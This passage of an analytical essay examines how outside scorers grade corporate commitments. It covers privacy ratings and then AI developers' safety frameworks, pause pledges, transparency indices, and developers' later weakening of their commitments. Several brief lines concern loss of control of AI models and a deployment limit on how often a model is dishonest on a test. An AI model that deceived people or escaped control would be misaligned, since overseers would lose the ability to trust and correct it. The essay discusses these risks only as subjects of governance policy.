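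By 2015, so many companies met EFF's older criteria that it combined three of them (warrants, transparency reports and law enforcement guidelines) into a single star for industry best practices. It added stars for disclosing how long companies keep deleted data, disclosing government requests to remove content, and opposing laws that would require security backdoors. EFF also became stricter about when companies had to notify users.

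The stars differed in how much a company had to do to earn them. A company could earn the star for notifying users by publishing a promise to do so, and EFF had no general way to check whether each notice went out. A transparency report required a company to keep records and publish figures. The court star required the most, because a company had to have resisted a demand, and the court record was evidence that wasn't written solely for the company's benefit.

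The court star was also the least fair, because a company might never have received an objectionable demand to fight, or might have fought one in secret and not been allowed to mention it. EFF acknowledged this and told readers not to treat a missing star as a failure. The tougher 2015 rubric left the category out, so in this respect it relied more on what companies said. Indicators based on conduct are often unfair in this way because they depend on events that don't happen to every company.

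### Inside the privacy office

*Designing Without Privacy* (2018), by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, draws on interviews with engineers, lawyers and privacy professionals to examine how companies' published privacy policies carry over into their products. Many engineers had little contact with privacy staff while designing products, and they tended to understand privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or keeping data secure. A company could therefore have a sincere privacy officer and a good policy without either having much influence on its products.

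Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) argues that companies often comply with privacy law symbolically. They write policies, train employees, appoint privacy officers and complete impact assessments, then present the paperwork as proof that they protect users. Lawyers and outside vendors encourage this by turning broad legal duties into checklists. Over time, regulators and courts may also accept the paperwork as proof, so weak practices can come to define what the law requires.

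Waldman describes a form of decoupling in which organizations adopt the structures outsiders expect and also help decide what outsiders will expect next. RDR gives points for privacy training, executive oversight and impact assessments, all of which can be symbols of the kind Waldman describes. If graders look to leading companies for examples of good practice, they may reward the paperwork those companies found easiest to produce.

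Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more favorable conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and found that some had real influence over business decisions and thought about users' expectations as well as legal compliance. The two accounts could both be true, because leading privacy officers know what their departments are trying to do, and the engineers Waldman interviewed know how much of that work reaches them. Neither set of interviews can show how common each situation is, but Waldman's are a good reason not to treat the existence of a privacy program as evidence of what the product does.

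The Twitter case could have arisen without anyone intending to deceive users. One team might have asked for phone numbers to secure accounts, while another built an advertising tool that used every phone number the company held. Both teams could have done this without reading the message that promised to "Safeguard your account". A well-written privacy policy would not have prevented this unless someone had compared it with both systems.

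### The case for scoring text anyway

RDR does not equate disclosure with good conduct. Its 2020 report says that "governance commitments are not leading to real change", and when it became independent again in 2026, it said in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* that its role was not to "facilitate transparency washing". It scores text because, it argues, people need information before they can choose a service or challenge a company. In its breach indicator, for example, it asks companies to explain their procedures in advance so that users can consider the risk before they sign up.

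Few users will read those procedures, but journalists, regulators and competitors can read them on users' behalf. They can also use a specific statement as evidence against the company, as the FTC did with Twitter's promise about account security. Twitter could have defended itself more easily if its request for a phone number had been vaguer. An index that gets companies to replace vague statements with specific ones can therefore be useful even if the companies only want a higher score.

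That benefit lasts only as long as the company keeps the statement. RDR warned in 2025 that large technology companies were "revising their policies to justify their existing behavior". This closes the gap between policy and practice by weakening the policy, and an auditor who checks only for compliance would record an improvement. A disclosure index can at least record which commitments a company removed. Mail.Ru, the Russian owner of the social network VK, was the most improved platform in 2020 because it had made new, explicit commitments to privacy and free expression. In 2025 Access Now asked the company, by then renamed VK, to make those commitments again.

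## What rubrics for AI safety frameworks can read of a commitment's binding force

Graders of privacy policies can sometimes compare a policy with what the company did, once a regulator or journalist has uncovered it. A safety framework mostly concerns AI models that the developer has not built yet. If a developer promises to stop training any model that could escape human control, and has never trained one, graders have no conduct to compare with the promise. They have to guess from the wording alone whether the developer will keep it when that becomes difficult.

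### Six parts of a binding promise

States also sign documents that sound firm and require little, a problem well known to scholars of international law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international agreements on three dimensions. *Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. *Precision* is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. *Delegation* is how much authority outsiders have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives outsiders almost no authority.

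For a safety framework, it helps to divide these dimensions into six parts. The most basic is a *stated duty*, such as "we will stop training" rather than "we may consider stopping." Treaties also use soft wording. Members of the International Monetary Fund, for example, need only "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

A duty to stop also needs a trigger that outsiders can check. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews criticisms of the early frameworks, including one about a threshold in OpenAI's first framework. The threshold depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase that reasonable readers could interpret differently. British government guidance proposes that thresholds be clear enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has reached them.

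Even a threshold that passes this test is of limited use if only the company has the information needed to apply it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote an unusually exact threshold from OpenAI's 2025 framework. A model reaches it by speeding up AI research so much that, for several months in a row, a generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. Outsiders can understand this threshold, but OpenAI will know long before they do whether a model has reached it.

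A framework should also have a *named decision-maker* responsible for ordering a pause, and specify who can overrule that person. OpenAI's framework sets up a Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence, but lets the company's leadership decide without the group's input.

*Limits on exceptions* matter because an exception in one paragraph can make a firm promise in another optional. Most arms control treaties let a country withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The European Convention on Human Rights allows exceptions in emergencies, but it defines them quite precisely and a court supervises them. Abbott and colleagues point out that this makes them much harder to abuse.

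*Limits on amendment* matter more for a safety framework than for a treaty, because a country needs the other parties' agreement to rewrite a treaty, while a developer is the sole author of its framework and can replace it at any time. A developer could limit itself by promising to give notice of changes, publish its reasons for them or get an outsider's approval.

Finally, a commitment should have a *consequence for breach*, preferably one that someone outside the company can bring about. A framework could provide for one itself, and laws such as California's now add fines for developers that break their own frameworks.

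| Part | What a reader can judge from the text | What needs evidence from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Stated duty | Whether the company "will" or "may" act | Whether staff treat it as a duty |
| Checkable trigger | Whether the threshold is specific | Test results, and how hard the company looked |
| Named decision-maker | Who decides and who can overrule | Whether that person can really refuse |
| Limits on exceptions | Who may waive the rule, and on what grounds | How often anyone has done so |
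| Limits on amendment | Notice, reasons, approval | Why the company made a change |
| Consequence for breach | What follows, and who can demand it | Whether anyone would discover the breach |

A reader can therefore learn something about all six parts by reading the whole document. But a commitment can still have no force if five parts are strong and one is weak. A firm duty to pause has no effect if nobody can tell when the model has reached the threshold, and even a perfect threshold doesn't help if the chief executive can waive it in private.

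A promise can be binding without being good. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles an hour less than usual. The vague rule slows them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would not slow them at all. Similarly, a developer could bind itself tightly to a threshold that a model would reach only after it was already dangerous.

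Abbott and colleagues also leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can ask whether firmer rules lead to better compliance. Graders of safety frameworks would likewise do well to record how binding a text is separately from whether the developer has kept to it.

### The first grading scheme

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed the first full grading scheme for these documents. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (*credibility* and *robustness*). Three concern whether the company will follow it (*feasibility*, *compliance* and *empowerment*), and two concern what outsiders can verify (*transparency* and *external scrutiny*). To make the criteria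 more concrete, the paper adds 21 indicators, such as whether it is clear who is responsible for carrying out the framework. It does not grade any real frameworks.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests that outside experts could grade frameworks by survey, or by a survey followed by a workshop where they discuss their grades and can revise them. Auditors with access to confidential information and staff could also do the grading. Their access would help most in judging credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, four of the rubric's seven criteria. The last three are the only criteria that concern whether the company will do what it says. Someone with only the document can judge how clear the commitments are more reliably than whether anyone will keep them.

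The scheme covers clear wording, assigned responsibility and outside audits, but has no indicator for exceptions. One indicator measures whether the company keeps its framework under review and updates it "where appropriate", which is sensible when the science is changing so fast, but none covers what stops the company from weakening or dropping a commitment in an update. Rewarding feasibility is also odd, because a company can make its commitments easier to meet by promising less, although this should lower its credibility grade if the graders notice.

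Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, partly because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else. They suggest that graders who want one number multiply the scores for the three groups, so that a very low score in one group would pull down the overall score.

### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

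SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies in a study by Stelling and colleagues, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They used 65 weighted criteria, mostly taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

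Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0 percent if the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10 if it barely acknowledges it, 25 for partial treatment, 50 for moderate treatment, 75 for substantial detail, 90 for excellent work and 100 for exemplary work. Discretionary language such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment, although on some criteria a company can offset the vague wording by letting outsiders audit what it does.

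The graders read only the frameworks, not research papers or company reports on individual models. This makes the comparison fairer to small companies that publish little, but it can change the ranking. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers much more than the framework, gave Meta 5 percent and DeepMind 20 percent.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. OpenAI scored 33 percent, the median was 18 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

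The *peer ceiling* shows what companies could achieve now. It is the sum of the highest mark any company earned on each criterion, with the usual weights applied. An imaginary framework would get this score by combining the best parts of existing ones, such as Amazon's description of its security, Anthropic's schedule for testing models and OpenAI's board committee. Even Cohere would contribute, because it best explained how it prioritizes risks.

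| Area | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Total | 18% | 34% | 54% |

A developer at the median could therefore triple its score by adopting the best existing clause for every criterion, but the resulting framework would not necessarily be more binding. It would have Anthropic's responsible officer and outside trust, the management committee of the Emirati technology company G42, and OpenAI's advisory group and board committee. Banks use several layers of oversight like this. But unless the framework also specified which body makes the final decision, a reader might find it harder than before to tell who can order a pause.

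### How discretionary language was marked

The criterion on pausing, on which no company scored above 50 percent, is a good test of the rule about discretionary language. It covers whether a company commits to stop developing or deploying a model when the required safeguards are missing, how it would stop before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

Four companies scored 50, but their promises vary widely in strength. Anthropic said it would pause training of more capable models until its security was good enough. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, though only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI promised to halt development at its most dangerous threshold. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues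 called this commitment heavily hedged but gave it the same score as the others.

Amazon scored 25 percent. It wrote that "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards", which is a firm commitment, even if Amazon decides what is appropriate. It lost marks because it promised nothing about development and may have meant only public releases. A broader commitment worded with "may" scored twice as much on this criterion. Each score is defensible on its own, since a pause that applies only to public release leaves out a lot. But when a single score covers both scope and firmness, readers can't tell which of the two a company lacks.

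Exceptions cause a similar problem when they appear in a different part of the document. Anthropic's policy said in a footnote that the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The graders counted the footnote against Anthropic under a criterion about whether the safeguards are enough to keep risk acceptable. That criterion is worth 3.25 of the 100 points under the published weights, so an exception that could weaken safeguards throughout the policy can lower the score there by at most 3.25 points, and the company keeps any points it received elsewhere for describing those safeguards.

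Two of the six parts of bindingness have no criterion of their own. None of the 65 criteria covers limits on the company's freedom to amend its framework, although one lists "continuous updates of the framework" among the signs of a healthy risk culture. None covers what happens if the company breaks a promise. The closest criterion covers whistleblowing, which may help people discover a breach but attaches no consequence to it.

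### How much of the gain is only drafting

A company could technically raise its score from 18 percent to 54 percent just by rewriting its framework, because the graders read only that document. A better question is how much the company could honestly write without changing what it does.

Governance has the largest gap between the median and the peer ceiling, at 55 percentage points, and accounts for about two fifths of the total gap. If Google DeepMind matched the governance ceiling and changed nothing else, including its thresholds and safeguards, its total score would rise from 20 percent to about 36 percent, above Anthropic's.

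A large company can earn some of those points by describing arrangements it probably already has. Microsoft earned 50 percent for internal audit, the highest mark of any company, by stating that its framework falls under its existing corporate procedures, which include independent internal audit. It earned 75 percent on whistleblowing for mentioning reporting channels it already had. This is belated disclosure, as with the utility described earlier that had long been saving water. Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether Microsoft's auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedure.

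Other clauses are quick to write but require years of work to honor. Amazon scored 0 on how often it tests its models because it said only that it did so "on an ongoing basis". Anthropic scored 100 for committing to a full assessment after every six months of accumulated improvements or whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. If Amazon copied that commitment, its total score would rise by 1.25 points, but it would then have to run the tests on that schedule or break the commitment.

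The gap is smallest in risk analysis, at 22 points, probably because companies have so little to copy. Stelling and colleagues suggest that mature governance practices exist but companies haven't adopted them, while good ways to analyze AI risk may not exist yet. No company has shown in advance that its safeguards would keep risk below a stated level, and companies can't produce that evidence by drafting policy language.

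Yet a lawyer could easily draft the text needed to satisfy one risk analysis criterion, worth about 2.3 points. It asks for a fully numerical *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk that a company is willing to accept. The study gives the example of a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. All twelve companies scored 0. As with the CHRB's unpopular promises, a statement that is easy to write can create problems for the company that publishes it. A company may not know how to show that it meets such a limit, and may not want to publish the probability of mass death that it considers acceptable.

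The companies wrote these frameworks before the study appeared, although SaferAI had published an earlier set of ratings in 2024. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how companies respond to this rubric. They do show where companies could gain marks. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues published the mark, the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Readers can use this to check the graders' work, but a company can also use it, as it would an ESG rater's draft report, to see which sentences its framework is missing.

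G42 is not among the leading developers, but it came third overall and second on governance. SaferAI, which graded the frameworks, had helped write G42's, as the study discloses. The result hints that good drafting advice can raise a company's score, though the help may also have led to real changes at G42, which set up a risk committee and promised annual outside audits.

### Three ways to promise a pause

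Suppose a developer wants to publish a commitment to pause. The following texts are invented, and the vague one is a single sentence:

"If we identify serious risks, we may consider pausing development or deployment, as appropriate."

A rubric-shaped version covers everything in SaferAI's criterion:

"If a model reaches a critical capability threshold and the required safeguards are not in place, we will pause its development and deployment until they are. We will test models monthly during training so that we can stop before they reach a threshold. If a released model reaches one, we will withdraw it within 72 hours."

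Twelve pages later, in the chapter on governance, the same document adds:

"The chief executive may approve alternatives to any safeguard in this framework if the remaining risk is acceptable."

A binding version might read:

"If a model solves 20 percent of the tasks in Annex A when our outside laboratory tests it, the head of safety will stop its training within 24 hours and withdraw it from use within 72. Nobody may waive this rule. Work will resume only after the laboratory reports publicly that the safeguards in Annex B have passed its tests. We will announce any change to this section, with reasons, 90 days in advance, and no change will apply to models already in training. If we break this commitment, customers may end their contracts and reclaim three months' fees."

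On SaferAI's scale, the vague version probably deserves 10 percent, because it barely mentions the subject. The main clause of the rubric-shaped version seems to deserve 75 percent. It contains a firm promise and describes both testing and withdrawal, which is more than any of the twelve real companies did. The binding version might get 90 percent. This criterion counts for 3.25 points of the total, so the marks are as follows.

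| Version | Mark for the main clause alone | Mark for the whole document | Points toward the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 10% | 10% | 0.3 either way |
| Rubric-shaped | 75% | 25% | 2.4, or 0.8 with the exception |
| Binding | 90% | 90% | 2.9 either way |

If the grader looks only at the main clause, a developer gains 2.1 points by replacing the vague version with one worded to match the rubric, and only another 0.5 by accepting a real constraint. If the grader also takes account of the exception, which is twelve pages away from the main clause, the first change gains 0.5 points and the second gains 2.1. The incentive to write a binding promise therefore depends largely on whether the grader connects the two passages.

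Graders can easily miss the connection between the exception and the pause commitment, because the exception doesn't mention pausing and a search for "pause" won't find it. The company must pause only when a required safeguard is missing. Once the chief executive approves an alternative, the safeguard no longer counts as missing, so no one has to override the pause and the company can continue without violating its policy.

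A careful grader would check who can change the conditions that trigger each commitment. The grader would also check whom the document names, since a policy written to fit the rubric identifies who can make a pause unnecessary but not who must order one. The grader may also find that the "critical capability threshold" has no clear definition.

SaferAI's graders seem to be good at spotting such exceptions. They noticed that Anthropic's policy let the chief executive and the responsible officer approve temporary measures in place of the required ones. They wrote that this created "significant discretionary authority" and scored the pause commitment at 50 percent. Anthropic's exception was narrower than the invented one, because the temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the required ones.

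Even good graders can drop a qualification when they score each criterion separately. G42 promised to seek outside experts' advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". Stelling and colleagues noted that qualification when they scored how outsiders check G42's safeguards, and gave a score of 25 percent. Under external audit, they quoted the same promise without the qualification as part of the case for a score of 90 percent. G42's separate promise of annual audits was firm and may justify the high score by itself.

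The way the study divided the scoring could make such slips more likely. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, and another scored the rest. In the invented framework, the second researcher would assess the promise to pause, while the first would assess the exception, which is in the governance chapter. Two more researchers reviewed all the scores, which gave them a chance to connect the promise with the exception.

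The binding version would also score better elsewhere in the rubric than the table suggests. Its numerical trigger would count toward another criterion worth 2.2 points, and its outside laboratory toward several more. No criterion covers the 90 days' notice or the customers' right to a refund, so a developer that wanted only the points would have no reason to keep them.

### Presence, quality and reputation

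Even the binding version doesn't show whether stopping at 20 percent is safe. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company could score well for clear thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising audits by people who lack the expertise or independence to do them well. To judge the quality of a commitment, graders would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work.

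Scoring a framework on its wording can also underrate a company. A company with strong safeguards and cautious lawyers may publish little, because a detailed promise creates legal risk. Stelling and colleagues reply that this legal risk is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. That is a fair answer if the score is meant to measure accountability, but the score still doesn't measure safety. They also say that flexible wording may suit a framework whose main purpose is to help a company learn, and that current frameworks do this better than they help outsiders hold the company to its word.

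They also warn that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Companies don't always keep their existing commitments. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share its safety test results, but released its model Grok 4 without the customary report.

Stelling and colleagues count five companies as leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside this group received the highest mark. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier can publish more ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a company can easily promise a pause if it doesn't expect to build a model that would require one.

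## How AI developers have responded to being scored

Several groups have graded AI developers more than once since 2023, so researchers can examine what developers did between grades. A developer can add text to its policies, disclose facts it had kept private, adopt a new practice, or ignore the grade. The best-documented responses are disclosures. New practices are hard to find, and several leading developers have given up promises that were earning them points.

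### What developers disclosed when researchers asked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies publish about their *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. It has 100 yes/no indicators, each worth one point, and nearly all concern disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the index, describes the project's aim as improving transparency by encouraging developers to share more.

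| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Web search | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports from all 14 | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7, search for 6 | Only 9 unchanged | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition, kept the questions from the first but asked developers to supply the answers. Of the 19 developers contacted, 14 sent reports. All eight developers that appeared in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. Gains ranged from 1 point for OpenAI to 50 for the Israeli startup AI21 Labs.

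Some of the rise in scores came from the new procedure, since a company that answers 100 questions will mention things that a web search misses. But Bommasani and colleagues also counted information that had not been public before, and found an average of 16.6 indicators per developer with such information. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Others explained how they enforce their usage policies, or stated that they had used no human labor to create training data. Developers made very little progress on giving outsiders access to their training data or on evaluating their safeguards, both of which require more work than answering questions.

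Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that some companies also set up internal processes for preparing the reports. These processes are a new practice, but they mainly serve the index.

For the 2025 edition, the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and left 9 unchanged. They also made some requirements stricter. Companies used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even a partial one, but now they must list the capabilities they specifically optimized for late in training. After these changes, the average score fell to 41. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon lost only 2 and Google 6.

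Most of this fall could be due to harder scoring criteria, as when Ranking Digital Rights added questions about algorithms in 2020. Mistral also sent no report in 2025, so the researchers had to search for its information. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Fewer companies took part, too. The team contacted 23 and received only 7 reports. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to businesses. Companies that declined could also avoid being scored. The researchers scored six important companies that had sent no report, but they did not score Microsoft,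 which took part in 2024 and declined in 2025.

Companies that received a score could still raise it after seeing a draft. They clarified, corrected or updated their information on about 19 indicators each, and scores rose by 9.7 points on average, roughly a quarter of the average final score. As with ESG raters' draft reports, the increase includes both new disclosures and old ones that the scorers had overlooked.

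### A promise and a scored question

The most persuasive case of an index drawing out new information concerns the security of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone who steals them has the model. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including some on protecting weights, but nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. OpenAI got the highest score, 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, 13 percent. A low score could mean that a company had broken its commitments or that it had kept them without telling anyone. The commitments were often so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them.

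The evidence was weakest on the security of model weights. Wan and colleagues recount that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about it at the end of 2024. The 2025 transparency index included a question on the subject, and 8 of its 13 companies earned the point. Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies overlap only partly, and the standards may differ, so the two figures don't measure the index's effect. Still, some companies answered a scored question after leaving a public promise unexplained for more than a year, though this doesn't establish that any of them improved their security.

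Large companies may care more about avoiding a bad score than getting a good one. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, took the top six places in the White House study, but the five members scored in the 2025 transparency index all landed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to stay off the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top. This would fit the ESG evidence that bad marks prompt more change than good ones. Meta doesn't fit as easily, because it fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025 among the six companies that appeared in all three editions of the index.

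### Responses to the AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gives developers letter grades for safety. Only 4 of the 37 indicators behind the overall grade concern safety frameworks. Of the eight companies that were also graded in December 2025, only Meta had improved by July 2026, from D to D+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D−, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. The other three companies' grades did not change, including Anthropic's C+, which was the highest in July.

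The institute also sends companies a survey about their practices. Five of eight answered for the December edition. Meta was the only American company that didn't, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta answered for the July edition and xAI did not. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The five companies that answered the July survey took the top five places.

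Answering the survey gives graders evidence they can't find elsewhere, so part of Meta's rise may be due to disclosure. But a company that takes safety more seriously may both do more about it and be more willing to answer.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, sees the growing participation as a sign of influence. "It shows that they care," he told Axios, adding that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. Tegmark has an interest in the index mattering, but he did give Kulp one specific example of an improvement, which was that Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy. That is a change in disclosure and doesn't by itself show that Google treats whistleblowers differently.

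Some of the institute's advice asks for more than disclosure. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) describes recommendations to each company on how to improve its practices and thereby its scores. The reviewers told OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides and psychosis linked to its products and to be less adversarial toward people who say the products harmed them, which it could not do just by editing its safety framework.

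Companies have said little in public about what they changed because of a grade. Mistral, which got an F in its first appearance in the index, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their model weights, because those companies' customers decide which safety controls to add. The objection may be fair, but it doesn't indicate that Mistral plans to change anything.

A scorecard may also fail to reach the developers it grades. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch alone and without funding, to record what leading developers were doing about safety and what they ought to do. Stein-Perlman wrote in the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that the original goal "involved getting attention", but that weeks before the launch it had become clear that this would not happen. The launch was mostly to get feedback on whether to continue.

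A redesigned version followed in May 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted not feeling "great about the numbers" and called the site mainly a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, it displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing. The exchange shows that at least one person at a developer had looked at the scores.

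### Promises that developers withdrew

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, from the seven developers that had revised theirs. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment or moved it out of the framework. If developers were mainly trying to score well, their frameworks should instead have become firmer once graders began to publish marks.

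| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |

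The 75 percent figure leaves out entirely new commitments. If they count as changes, the share that weakened a framework drops to 48 percent. Zhu also treated any change that went in both directions as a weakening, used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and had no other person code the changes independently. However, the 75 percent figure doesn't depend on any one company, since it stays between 67 and 78 percent when any single developer is left out.

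Stelling and colleagues had already noticed commitments that weakened without a clear justification. One change they flagged was to Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold had described progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The 2025 revision compared progress only with "historical rates", though DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. DeepMind also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI's rubric rewards measurable thresholds and clear responsibility, so neither edit looks like an attempt to earn points.

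Anthropic's February 2026 revision is even harder to explain as an attempt to raise its score. The company dropped its promise to pause training on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. It now says it will delay development as needed if it has a significant lead over competitors, and it has turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explained the changes at length, arguing that it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable.

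Anthropic also dropped the computing-power trigger from the testing schedule that had earned it 100 percent from SaferAI. It might keep some of those points with its new promise of a risk report every three to six months. SaferAI had published its marks for each of these commitments only about two months earlier, so Anthropic could easily have looked up which points it risked losing.

xAI seems to have paid the least attention to its graders, and not only in releasing Grok 4 without the customary report. Its framework from December 2025 contained a numerical limit: xAI would deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That is a lax standard, but an outsider could check it. In June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general statement about acceptable risk. It published no account of what had changed in this or any other revision.

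Meta comes closest to what critics of scoring would predict, since its framework grew longer and its central promise weaker while its grade in the AI Safety Index rose. In 2026 it added 57 commitments, more than any other developer did in one revision, but it also changed the consequence of reaching its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The higher grade may have had other causes, because the index covers much more than the framework and Meta had also begun to answer the survey. Some of the new text also had substance. The index describes Meta's provisions on losing control of a model as a constructive attempt, although the reviewers considered the whole industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

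### What the weaker promises cost

The July 2026 index is the main re-scoring since these revisions. Its reviewers noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and accused them of "moving goalposts". Yet these four companies received the highest grades for safety frameworks, from B− for Anthropic to C− for Meta, presumably because the others had promised even less. A developer that cares mainly about its rank can therefore weaken its framework with little penalty, as long as it stays ahead of the rest or they weaken theirs too.

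Graders also have to notice a change before they can mark it down. Zhu checked whether a reader of each company's account of a revision would learn what had happened to each commitment. For 64 percent of the changes, the reader would miss which commitment had changed, the direction of the change, or both. This was true of 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. The two rates hardly differed on a looser test of whether the account pointed to the affected group of commitments. The companies usually mention the general subject of a change but are vaguer about its direction when it weakens a commitment.

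Some policy changes don't come with a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file containing version 1.1 of its framework with an edited one under the same label. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and Meta deleted the words "match or". A grader using the old file would have scored a broader commitment than the one in force.

### Text written for a law

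Developers write some new text in response to laws rather than graders. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, less than two weeks before California's law on such documents took effect. Its clause on publishing updates follows the statute almost word for word, as Zhu points out. The law clearly shaped at least that clause and is probably why the document exists.

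Legal requirements can also lead a company to weaken a commitment. Microsoft had said it would discuss improvements to its framework every six months. Its 2026 revision changed this to at least every twelve months, which the company explained as aligning with "regulatory obligations". The EU's code of practice allows intervals of up to twelve months.

A second document also makes scoring harder. Anthropic's main policy used to describe plans for security audits in detail, including tests by well-known outside experts. In February 2026 Anthropic removed these plans from the policy, leaving only a weaker, more general statement in its compliance framework. A grader who reads only the main policy would miss that statement and conclude that Anthropic had dropped the subject.

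### Did the scores cause any of this?

Developers had reasons other than scores for most of what they did.

| Case | Kind of response | Other likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about training, 2024 | New disclosure | Researchers asked for them directly |
| Security of model weights, 2025 | New disclosure | Earlier promises to the White House |
| Google's whistleblower policy | New disclosure | New legal protection for whistleblowers |
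| Reporting processes for the transparency index | New practice | None obvious |
| G42's framework | New text, perhaps new practice | SaferAI helped write it |
| Meta's 2026 additions | New text | New laws on safety frameworks |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | New text | California's law |
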